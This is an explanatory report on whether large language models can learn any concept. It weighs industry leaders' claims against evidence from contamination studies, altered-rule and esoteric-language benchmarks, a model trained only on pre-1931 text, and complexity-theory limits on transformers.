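# Whether large language models can learn any concept, in training and in context

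## What is claimed, and what the words mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers train a large network of simple calculations on an enormous quantity of writing until it predicts the next word well. The resulting model can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Several people who run the companies behind these models have said that a model can learn anything that has a pattern, either during training or afterwards, from what a user types into it. Other researchers, some equally distinguished, think this claim is false, or true only in a sense that has little to do with what a given model will actually learn.

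### The claim and the case against it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the broadest version of the claim. In a September 2024 essay quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, he wrote that humanity had discovered "an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data". The algorithm is deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. A distribution describes what a source produces and how often. Altman added in brackets that the algorithm really learns the underlying rules that produce the data, which is a much stronger claim. Someone who looks through a thousand restaurant bills will learn that totals mostly fall between 20 and 80 and often end in .50. They may then guess the next total fairly well without having worked out that it is the sum of the lines above, though they would need to add those lines to guess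 it perfectly.

Altman also had a commercial interest in the claim. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* reported at the time that OpenAI was close to raising about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. It also reported that many people with technical expertise doubted OpenAI's approach alone would solve the remaining problems.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made two claims that are easily confused. In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he conjectured that any pattern found in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. His evidence was AlphaFold, the program that won him a share of the prize. A typical protein could fold into something like 10³⁰⁰ shapes, yet real proteins fold into theirs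 within milliseconds, so something must guide the folding. From about 170,000 known structures, AlphaFold learned enough about what guides it to predict the shapes of some 200 million proteins. Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, gives the reasoning behind the conjecture: most things in nature have a stable structure that survived over time, so there is probably a pattern for a network to find. The conjecture is that patterns in nature, but not necessarily other patterns, can be learned efficiently, and it is not about language models. AlphaFold's designers built evolutionary and physical constraints into it, so its success is evidence for learning systems designed to fit the problem.

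A year later Hassabis dropped both the restriction to nature and the promise of efficiency. He was responding to Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect"; The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides. Hassabis argued that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory", provided it also has the data. He added that the human brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including language models) are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has unlimited time and memory.

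LeCun begins by arguing that people think their intelligence is general because they cannot see what they are unable to do. His favourite example is chess. He says "we suck at it" because playing well means searching a branching tree of moves and replies, and human memory is too small to hold much of the tree. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he adds that a $30 gadget can beat most of us. Robots, however, still struggle with things any cat can do. How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to its actual difficulty, and human intelligence looks like a set of abilities that evolution selected because they helped the species survive.

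*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) takes this further. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by the standard of humans, who are bad at it. He is not good compared with a chess program that is not especially difficult to write.

Hassabis thinks this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He finds it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He partly agrees with LeCun, accepting that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem (no single learning method is best for every problem) implies. Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two. They follow the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in defining universal intelligence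 as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Generality in Hassabis's sense seems to be the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that people have neither ability. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they regard as far from obvious, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

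Each side has an argument that proves less than it seems to. Goldfeder and colleagues argue from the number of possible functions, of which a person can represent an infinitesimal fraction. But most of those functions have no pattern, so nobody would call them concepts, and a claim about anything that has a pattern doesn't cover them. For example, 20 yes-or-no features can describe about a million different objects, and there are 2 to the power of about a million ways to sort those objects into two groups. Nearly all of those sortings have no description much shorter than the full list of a million answers. LeCun himself observes much the same thing in LeCun and Manyika, that by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random.

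The Turing-machine argument has its own gap, because being able to compute something is different from being able to learn it. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but it doesn't learn anything by itself. It could learn, in a sense, by trying every possible program up to some length, with a time limit on each, and keeping the shortest one that fits the examples. Given enough examples, this would find any rule that a program of that length can compute in that time. But the search would be hopelessly long, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of just 300 bits, roughly the space taken up by 37 characters of text. The claim therefore depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time". Whether transformers, the networks inside language models, fit the Turing-machine description is a separate mathematical question. Even if they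 do, a theorem about what a machine can compute doesn't establish how any learner would find the right program.

Hassabis and LeCun use different vocabulary, but they agree more than their exchange on X suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. They disagree about whether generality in principle is worth discussing, and about language models. At Davos in January 2026, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), Hassabis said that human-level AI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and LeCun said that training on text would never get there. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun argues that experts can teach a model the answers to common questions, but the supply of questions is infinite, and a model that looked brilliant can fail on a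 basic notion because nobody trained it on that version of the question. LeCun also has a stake in this, because he left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of system.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an argument by UC San Diego researchers that general intelligence should never have required universality. That may well be right about the word "general", but it doesn't settle which concepts a model can learn.

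Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, extended the claim from training to the prompt. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that "there's real learning that happens in context", meaning from the text a user gives a trained model. A model can read a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks. He thought that this, together with what the model learns in training, might be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

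### How a language model learns

To weigh any of this, one has to know what happens inside the program and when.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can list the probabilities because its vocabulary is finite. LeCun points out that nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which is one reason he thinks language was the easy case.

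Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", so the network's computation at "cabinet" has to draw on "keys", three words back. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, from which an attention layer computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at "cabinet" with the key of each token up to that point, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those shares. If "keys" gets a share of 0.7, most of the mix comes from its value. A further step transforms the result at each position separately. A large model stacks dozens of such layers and uses the output of the last one to compute the probabilities for the next token.

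The weights are the numbers that determine all these comparisons and transformations. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts them to useful values. The training software feeds the network a stretch of real text and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about baseball into the model, so any it ends up with are there because they helped it predict the next token.

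Two kinds of further training usually follow. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples or documents, such as answers written by experts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People can score the attempts, but if the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it much more cheaply.

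After training, ordinary use of a model, such as a conversation, doesn't change its weights. The model relies on its context window, the text it can take into account at once, including the prompt and its own output so far. Patel recalls windows of about 2,000 tokens in 2020 and 128,000 a few years later, and by early 2026 Amodei was talking about a million.

In-context learning is improvement that comes from what is in the context window, with no change to the weights. Amodei gives an example from the early models. When a model is given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, then a floor area with no price, it fills in a plausible figure. In effect it has fitted a line through the points. He calls the result "not great", but the model had never seen that exact list before. A larger example is a programmer in a new job, who spends most of the first six months understanding the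 company's code. A model can read the code into its context window and start work.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before it gives 408. Those steps are added to the context window, so the model can add 340 and 68 instead of having to produce 408 in a single pass through its layers.

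A model can learn from training, which changes its weights and so affects every later conversation, or from a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. What it learns from a prompt is lost when the text is removed, unless someone saves the text and supplies it again. Human learning has no exact counterpart to either. Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He calls in-context learning a slightly weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job.

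### What counts as a concept

In this report, a concept is a rule, category, word meaning, pattern of facts or way of working that a learner can apply to cases it has not seen. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is not a concept in this sense, because there are no new cases to apply it to.

Mammal is a category, and a learner who has it will count the pangolin as a mammal, despite its scales, on hearing that the mother suckles her young. For a word meaning, suppose a family says "snerp" for the cold inch of tea at the bottom of a mug. A visitor who has learned the word will know what to do when asked to tip out the snerps before washing up, and won't call a full mug one. Long multiplication is a skill, and having it means getting the right answer to problems nobody has set before. The rules of an environment might be those of a video game that comes without instructions, where a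 door opens only after the player has stood on two red tiles. A player who has worked that out will look for red tiles on the next level.

This definition covers only what a learner can do with new cases. It doesn't settle whether a program that meets it also understands in some deeper sense, but a person deciding whether to rely on a model can usually set that question aside.

It matters whether a test measures what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AI partly by which of these they require. If a model plays decent chess on the day of its release, that shows chess was somewhere in its training, but not that the model could learn a board game invented last week. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, made a similar distinction in 2026. The Decoder reported that he called current models strong at code and mathematics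 but said they still lacked the ability to learn from experience.

### Four claims in one slogan

"It can learn anything" runs together at least four claims:

1. The network can represent any concept. Some setting of the weights makes it compute the concept, whether or not anyone ever finds that setting.
2. Training can find the concept. The training method arrives at such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computation. A concept of which this is true is learnable, which is more than representable.
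3. The finished model can pick the concept up from its prompt, with its weights fixed.
4. The model learns it about as cheaply as a person would, from a similar number of examples or attempts. The usual name for this is sample efficiency.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next. Hassabis's point about Turing machines concerns what a network can represent, and only the words "given enough time" connect it to training. Altman was talking about training. Amodei asserts both that training works and that models learn from prompts. None of the three says that models learn from as few examples as people do. Hassabis named learning from a few examples as a gap when he spoke at Davos, and Amodei told Patel that the difference in sample efficiency is real. But a listener is likely to hear that claim anyway, because saying that a new colleague can learn anything implies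 that she will get it after a few tries.

English shows that some of these claims can hold for a concept while others fail. Language models write grammatical English, so some setting of the weights must produce it, and training must be able to find one. But training uses far more language than a person does. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 146 million words. A trillion words is nearly 7,000 times that, and pretraining uses trillions of tokens. A prompt could not have taught English to an untrained model, because a network with random weights produces gibberish whatever the prompt.

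The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. It also learned the history of the samurai, the rules of baseball and a good deal of electronics from those trillions of tokens, and it started from random weights, while the person started with a brain already shaped by evolution. Amodei suggests that this head start partly explains the difference, but admits that he doesn't know the full answer. After pretraining, the same model that needed trillions of tokens to learn English can work out roughly how price varies with floor area from a short list of houses.

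## Telling learning from recall

In Amodei's example of the house prices, the model may have worked out the pattern from the list, or it may have already learned the pattern from property listings during pretraining. In the second case, the list only showed it what sort of answer the user wanted. The price it gives looks the same either way. This problem is usually called contamination, which means that the training data contains test material or close copies of it. Because of contamination, a good score on its own is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from the examples it was given.

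### A fair test

A test that can tell learning from recall has six steps:

1. Choose a concept that the model cannot have met.
2. Record the model's score before any teaching.
3. Teach the concept, by training or in the prompt.
4. Test the model on cases that did not appear in the teaching.
5. Test a different use of the same concept.
6. Put a control through the same steps. This can be the same model with different teaching, or a similar model with a different past.

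Suppose objects are red or blue, small or large, and round or square, which makes eight kinds. An experimenter uses the invented word "tarvel" for anything that is either red or both small and round. Five of the eight kinds are tarvels: the four red ones and the small, round blue one. Before any teaching, a model that always answers "yes" will score 62.5%, and one that guesses at random will score about half. A score of 62.5% after teaching would therefore not be evidence of learning.

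Suppose the model learns only that red things are tarvels. It is right about seven of the eight kinds and scores 87.5%, but it gets the small blue ball wrong, which a model with the whole rule would get right. In a test of 40 questions, five for each kind, the two models would give the same answers to 35. Accuracy is generally a poor sign that a model has recovered a rule, and only the score on the five questions about the small blue ball distinguishes the models here.

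Two more wrong rules score 87.5%. "Red or small" wrongly accepts the small blue cube, and "red or round" wrongly accepts the large blue ball. The experimenter therefore has to anticipate the wrong rules a learner might form, include cases where each gives a different answer from the right rule, and report the score for each kind of object separately.

The teaching examples need to be chosen with the same care. If they leave out the small blue ball, "red" fits all of them and is the simpler rule, so a learner could reasonably settle on it. But if they cover all eight kinds, a model could score 100% by storing eight answers, without learning a rule. One remedy is to add features that don't matter, such as material, so that the model sees a small blue wooden ball in the teaching and a small blue glass one in the test. Another is to ask questions whose answers aren't among the eight. A learner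 who has the concept can explain how to turn a large blue ball into a tarvel (shrink it or paint it red), and can infer that a blue tarvel must be small.

An easy control is to give the same model the same examples with the labels shuffled. If its score also rises, the model learned something other than the rule from the examples, perhaps just that most objects are tarvels.

### How contamination defeats the test

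Contamination can spoil each of these steps. Choosing a concept that is new to a model requires knowing what was in its training data, which companies rarely publish. Even when they do, searching for the exact words of a test will miss paraphrases.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such a search misses. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that would teach a model to solve a given test problem, whatever the wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. They searched all of the data from later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true figure for CodeForces is probably higher. Developers normally run filters to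 remove test material, but no single filter caught more than 6.5% of these matches.

Training data can also contain the test. Spiesberger and colleagues found about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

A low score before teaching is ambiguous, because the model may already have the concept but not recognise the task. In that case, a few examples clarify the task, and the score jumps even though the model has learned very little.

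Testing on unseen cases is a weaker safeguard against all this than it looks. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 85% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training. A test on that half alone would have shown a gain of about 20 points on unseen cases. Yet the model did no better on TrueDetective, a different set of mystery puzzles, though this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there. The model had learned something, since it solved stories it had never seen, but probably how to do MuSR puzzles rather than how to solve mysteries. In contrast, training on rewritten Python problems from MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python exercises, from 55% to 67%. Distinguishing this wider gain from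 the narrow one required testing on a second set of problems.

The same work shows why a control matters. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem, and they fine-tuned several models on data with duplicates of MuSR puzzles at that rate. One of them, Qwen3-8B, ended 9.9 points higher on unseen puzzles than a control that had the same training without the duplicates. But the control had also gained 7.8 points from the ordinary training data. Without the control, the duplicates would seem to have added nearly 18 points. With Olmo 3, the control got worse late in training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for part of the 11.4-point gap between it and the model trained with duplicates.

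For many purposes, the difference between learning and recall doesn't matter. Someone who wants a Python exercise solved has no reason to care whether the training data included a similar one, and Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may add every common task to that data. They call the gains on these tests confounded, which is a weaker criticism than calling them illusory. But the claim that a model can learn anything also covers tasks that nobody thought to include, and a contaminated test can't measure how well a model learns those.

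### Invented words and altered rules

Testing a model with an invented word avoids the need to search the training data, because a word nobody has printed can't be in it. But only the label may be new. If "snerp" is defined in terms of tea, mugs and dregs, the model already has those concepts from pretraining. Attaching a word to them is real learning, but it is a small step and weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar idea. The word also stops being new once somebody publishes the test. ARC-AGI-3 goes further and uses whole invented games that come without instructions.

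Altering a familiar rule makes a harder test, because the answer the model would recall is now wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks and tested four models of the time, including GPT-4. One task was addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 36 + 25 is 62 instead of 61. Another task used "ThonPy", a made-up language identical to Python except that it counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. A third was to judge whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

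A model might fail such a task because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a much easier question to check for this. In base 9, for example, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

The pattern of failures also suggests recall. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but appear less often in text. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap for the rare bases but didn't close it, and the last few examples helped little. Still, GPT-4 scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues concluded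 that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

Their method has two weaknesses, which they acknowledge. The altered task may be harder in itself, which would make the models look worse than they are. A musician, for example, may find a note in an unusual key by first recalling the tune in the usual key and then shifting it. Base 9 and swapped chess pieces also exist outside the experiment, so the models' training data probably included them, which makes the models look better than they are.

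Some later models have shown the same gap. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two fairly small models trained with reinforcement learning, one with 7 billion weights and one with 3 billion. When the problems stated a rule that contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In their chains of thought, the models used the familiar rule instead.

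In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked the models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five languages that programmers invented largely as jokes. In one of these, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. In May 2026, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, listed 684,596 projects under Python and 125 under Whitespace. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The best result in the joke languages was nine problems (11.2%), and no model solved any in Whitespace. The prompt included the language's full documentation. Adding three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 points. The nine problems were solved in a set-up that let the model run its program and correct it up to five times.

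The drop from 100% to 11% must come partly from the joke languages being unfamiliar and partly from their being difficult by design, and the headline figures don't separate the two. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the models can program only in languages they have seen a lot of. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, so a program adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting one from the first and adding one to the second, whereas Python has a plus sign. All five languages can express any program, as Sharma and Chopra stress, but that doesn't make the programs equally easy to write. ThonPy is a cleaner comparison because it is almost exactly as hard as Python. The scores also belong to models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

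### A model that stops at 1930

A more drastic way to keep a concept out of the training data is to use only text from before anybody had thought of it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Alan Turing described his idealised computer in 1936, and the first version of Python appeared in 1991, so neither should be in that text. They also trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on text from the web, which includes plenty of code. This is the cleanest test of its kind so far, because the evidence that a concept is new to the model comes from the dates of the text rather than from a guess about what a company put in its data.

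Levine and colleagues then tested whether such a model could learn Python from its prompt. They used HumanEval, in which each problem describes a short function that the model has to write. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 tries at every problem, and counted a problem as solved if any try worked. This standard is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each try would be counted as solving the problem 63% of the time.

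Even so, the models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly but steadily with more training computation. All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

In talkie's most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the line and changed one plus sign to a minus, which was correct. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the line contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied it and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries. The idea of a shift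 cipher was also not new to talkie, since Julius Caesar used one. The notation was new, and talkie picked up enough of it from a few examples to write short programs that run.

The modern twin controls well for the model's size and design but imperfectly for the data. Software had to transcribe all the old text from scans, and it garbled many pages. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions got only 30% of the benefit it would have got from human ones. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Talkie's poor results in Python may therefore come partly from bad transcription as well as from the absence of code. On general tests, talkie trails its twin in knowledge, and leaving out questions about things after 1930 closes roughly half of the gap. The two are similar in basic language understanding and numeracy.

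Levine and colleagues describe models like this as free of contamination by construction, but some later text got into the training data. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through modern introductions or footnotes in old documents, or through documents catalogued with the wrong date.

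Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the leak independently. They asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. It never gave both the right year and correct details, and it gave correct details without the right year for 0.9% of the events. The leak therefore looks small, but talkie gave both for only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, so it may also contain later facts that it can't produce on request. In their own model, which stops at 1913, Luo and colleagues traced a mention of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that the catalogue had dated by its first volume. Only leaked programs would matter for the Python test, and a model that had read many of those would probably write more than one line.

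The same measurements show that a low first score can be misleading. Before its chat training, talkie recalled 2.9% of the earlier events, against 34.5% afterwards. Some of the gain may be new knowledge, because the chat training drew partly on old encyclopedias. But much of it probably reflects facts already in the weights that the model couldn't produce in answer to a question until after its chat training.

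### The same model after 100,000 repairs

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm trained the same base model on far more programming than a handful of functions in a prompt, fine-tuning it on 100,000 transcripts in which an AI agent reads code, runs commands and fixes a software fault. The test was 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults from open-source Python projects, where a repair counts only if the project's tests then pass. Over five runs, the model solved an average of 4.48% of the tasks, or about 20.

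That score is very low by the standards of current coding models, but it is rather impressive evidence of learning, because the base model was trained on text written before digital computers existed, and recalling such text can't repair a Python project. Nearly everything talkie used to fix those 20 faults came from the transcripts, apart from English, arithmetic and any general habits of reasoning it learned from the old books.

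After the same fine-tuning, the modern twin, ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*, reached 5.75%. That is a surprisingly small advantage for a model whose pretraining data included code throughout. In individual runs, the model trained on old text solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks, and the twin solved 31, 23 and 23. The twin solved about six more on average, but about half of that lead comes from its best run, and with so few runs the difference could be chance.

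The experiment gives strong evidence that fine-tuning can teach a skill that was wholly absent from pretraining, but weak evidence about how much pretraining on code helps. Both models failed about 19 tasks in 20, so the tasks were too hard to measure the difference between them well. On easier problems, with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the modern models were far ahead.

The experiment also omits parts of a fair test. ricdomolm gives no score for either model before the fine-tuning, though talkie's would almost certainly have been zero. And because the transcripts and the test both focused on repair, the scores don't show whether the model could design a new program or explain what an existing one does.

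A larger pair of models would make a better experiment, because a stronger model would fail less often, making a difference easier to detect. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a successor about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. It doesn't seem to have appeared on schedule, since in September *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-weight talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which should be enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

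## Can the network represent the concept?

After fine-tuning, talkie repaired about 20 faults in Python projects, so some setting of its 13 billion weights must produce those repairs. For a concept that no model has learned yet, there is no such proof, and whether a suitable setting exists is a mathematical question. If none exists, more training can't help. The concept might need more sequential steps than the network can carry out, or more storage than its weights provide.

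### Universal approximation

In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved the broadest theorem in this area, that transformers can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. A function is continuous if its output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. Formally, let f be a continuous function that turns n tokens, each a list of d numbers within fixed limits, into n lists of d numbers. Then for every error ε > 0 there is a transformer g whose distance from f, averaged over the inputs, is at most ε. Because the distance is an average, g may still be badly wrong on a small share of inputs.

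The proof builds a network that works like a huge lookup table. It divides the space of inputs into cubes of width δ, and a series of layers rounds each input to the corner of its cube. Attention layers then give every token a number that identifies the whole sequence around it, so the "I" in "I am happy" gets a different number from the "I" in "I am Bob". More layers turn each number into the right output.

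The layers can be very narrow, but the table needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) of them. For ten tokens (n = 10), one number per token (d = 1) and cubes a tenth of a unit wide (δ = 0.1), it needs about 100 billion layers, while a large model has dozens. Yun and colleagues showed that no construction can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case, because an arbitrary continuous function has too many separate values to store.

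The theorem therefore guarantees that some network exists for each function and each input length, but not that any particular model is big enough. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, make the same objection and ask instead how large a network has to be for a given task.

### What fits into a single pass

A trained model has a fixed number of layers, so it computes each next token in a fixed number of sequential stages. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out how much this rules out by comparing transformers with threshold circuits. A threshold circuit consists of simple gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a set threshold. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, their depth stays fixed and their number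 of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

There is a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. O(log n) means at most some constant times the logarithm of n. For a million tokens the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the assumption is roughly in line with the 16-bit or 32-bit numbers in real models. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical.

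Several familiar problems probably lie outside TC⁰, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. This depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. Complexity theorists widely believe the conjecture, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) pointed out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody had proved that even one problem ordinary computers solve efficiently lies outside TC⁰.

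The bound also concerns exact answers on inputs of every length. A model may still get most long cases right, or solve such a problem perfectly when the input is short, which Merrill and Sabharwal note their result doesn't rule out.

They trace the limit to parallelism, the property that made transformers successful. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, which makes training on trillions of tokens feasible but keeps the computation shallow. They suspect, but have not proved, that any equally parallel design will have a similar limit.

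### Five cups

Suppose there are five cups in a row, with balls A, B, C, D and E under them. Someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, and ball A ends up fifth. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, ball A would have ended up third. The ball's final position therefore depends on the order of the swaps as well as how often each one occurred.

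Merrill and colleagues use this puzzle as their standard example of a task that a single pass can't handle. Formally, it is the word problem for S₅, the group of all permutations of five objects. The task is to find the combined effect of a list of these permutations. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through lists of every length in one pass. This argument works only for five or more cups. With three, a shallow circuit can get the answer by counting.

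Tracking the cups matters because other tasks contain the same problem. Following a story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma keep trading coins is one example, and following a Python program that keeps swapping the entries of a list is another. Merrill and colleagues found a chess position in which a sequence of 12 moves has the same effect as one swap. So a model that could always tell, in one pass, where the pieces stand after a list of moves could also track the cups.

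In practice the bound still allows long lists of shuffles. A network has to keep the shuffles in order, but it can group them in any way. For example, it can merge the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds of merging, and a million take 20. If each round uses only a layer or two, a model with dozens of layers could in principle track a very long list.

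Small models do learn to do roughly this. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on sequences of 100 shuffles and examined what each layer had computed. The number of shuffles a layer had combined grew exponentially with depth, as expected from the merging method. Some models also used a shortcut, first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, and these generally did worse on longer sequences. Accuracy was perfect up to about the training length and then dropped steeply. The model used in most of the experiments has 12 layers, and 100 shuffles need only seven rounds of merging, so the drop probably comes from the solution the model learned rather than from a limit on what the network could represent.

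An experiment by Merrill and colleagues also doesn't separate the two limits. The number of layers their transformers needed for 90% accuracy grew with the length of the list, while a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a running state, needed only one. But the transformers also needed more layers for longer lists in an easier version of the task, which does lie in TC⁰. Either transformers can't express everything in TC⁰, or training didn't find the shallow solution.

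Very short lists of swaps are a poor test of this because a random swap of two cups moves a given ball only 40% of the time. A model that always answers "it hasn't moved" is therefore right 60% of the time after one swap, but only about 22% of the time after five, close to the 20% expected by chance. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), which tests models on a visual version of the shell game, accounts for this by comparing each score with a baseline that uses only the ball's starting place and the number of swaps.

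### What written steps add

All these limits apply to a model that must answer immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought feeds its own output back into its input, and Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude that case from their bound.

For the cups, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap: CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA. Five balls have 120 possible arrangements and five cups have ten possible swaps, so each step is a lookup in a table of 1,200 entries. A million swaps take a million lookups, all equally hard. The network also has to find the next swap in the list, which attention can do by comparing each swap's position with the number of steps the model has written.

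Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The models solved the five-object task when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. Because worked steps also give a model more to learn from, the researchers added a control in which the model got the same intermediate arrangements as training targets but had to compute everything in one pass. Only the models that wrote out the steps did well.

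The same work gives a formal explanation. Li and colleagues showed that one pass is even weaker than TC⁰ if the internal numbers have a constant number of bits and the machine rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. Such a network can't take a majority vote once the input is long enough. But with T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, by writing the output of one gate per token. This fits an earlier finding that models gain nothing from writing a row of dots before the answer, since the dots carry no intermediate results. A weakness of the proof is that it needs a different network for every input length, because it stores the circuit's wiring in the codes that mark each token's position.

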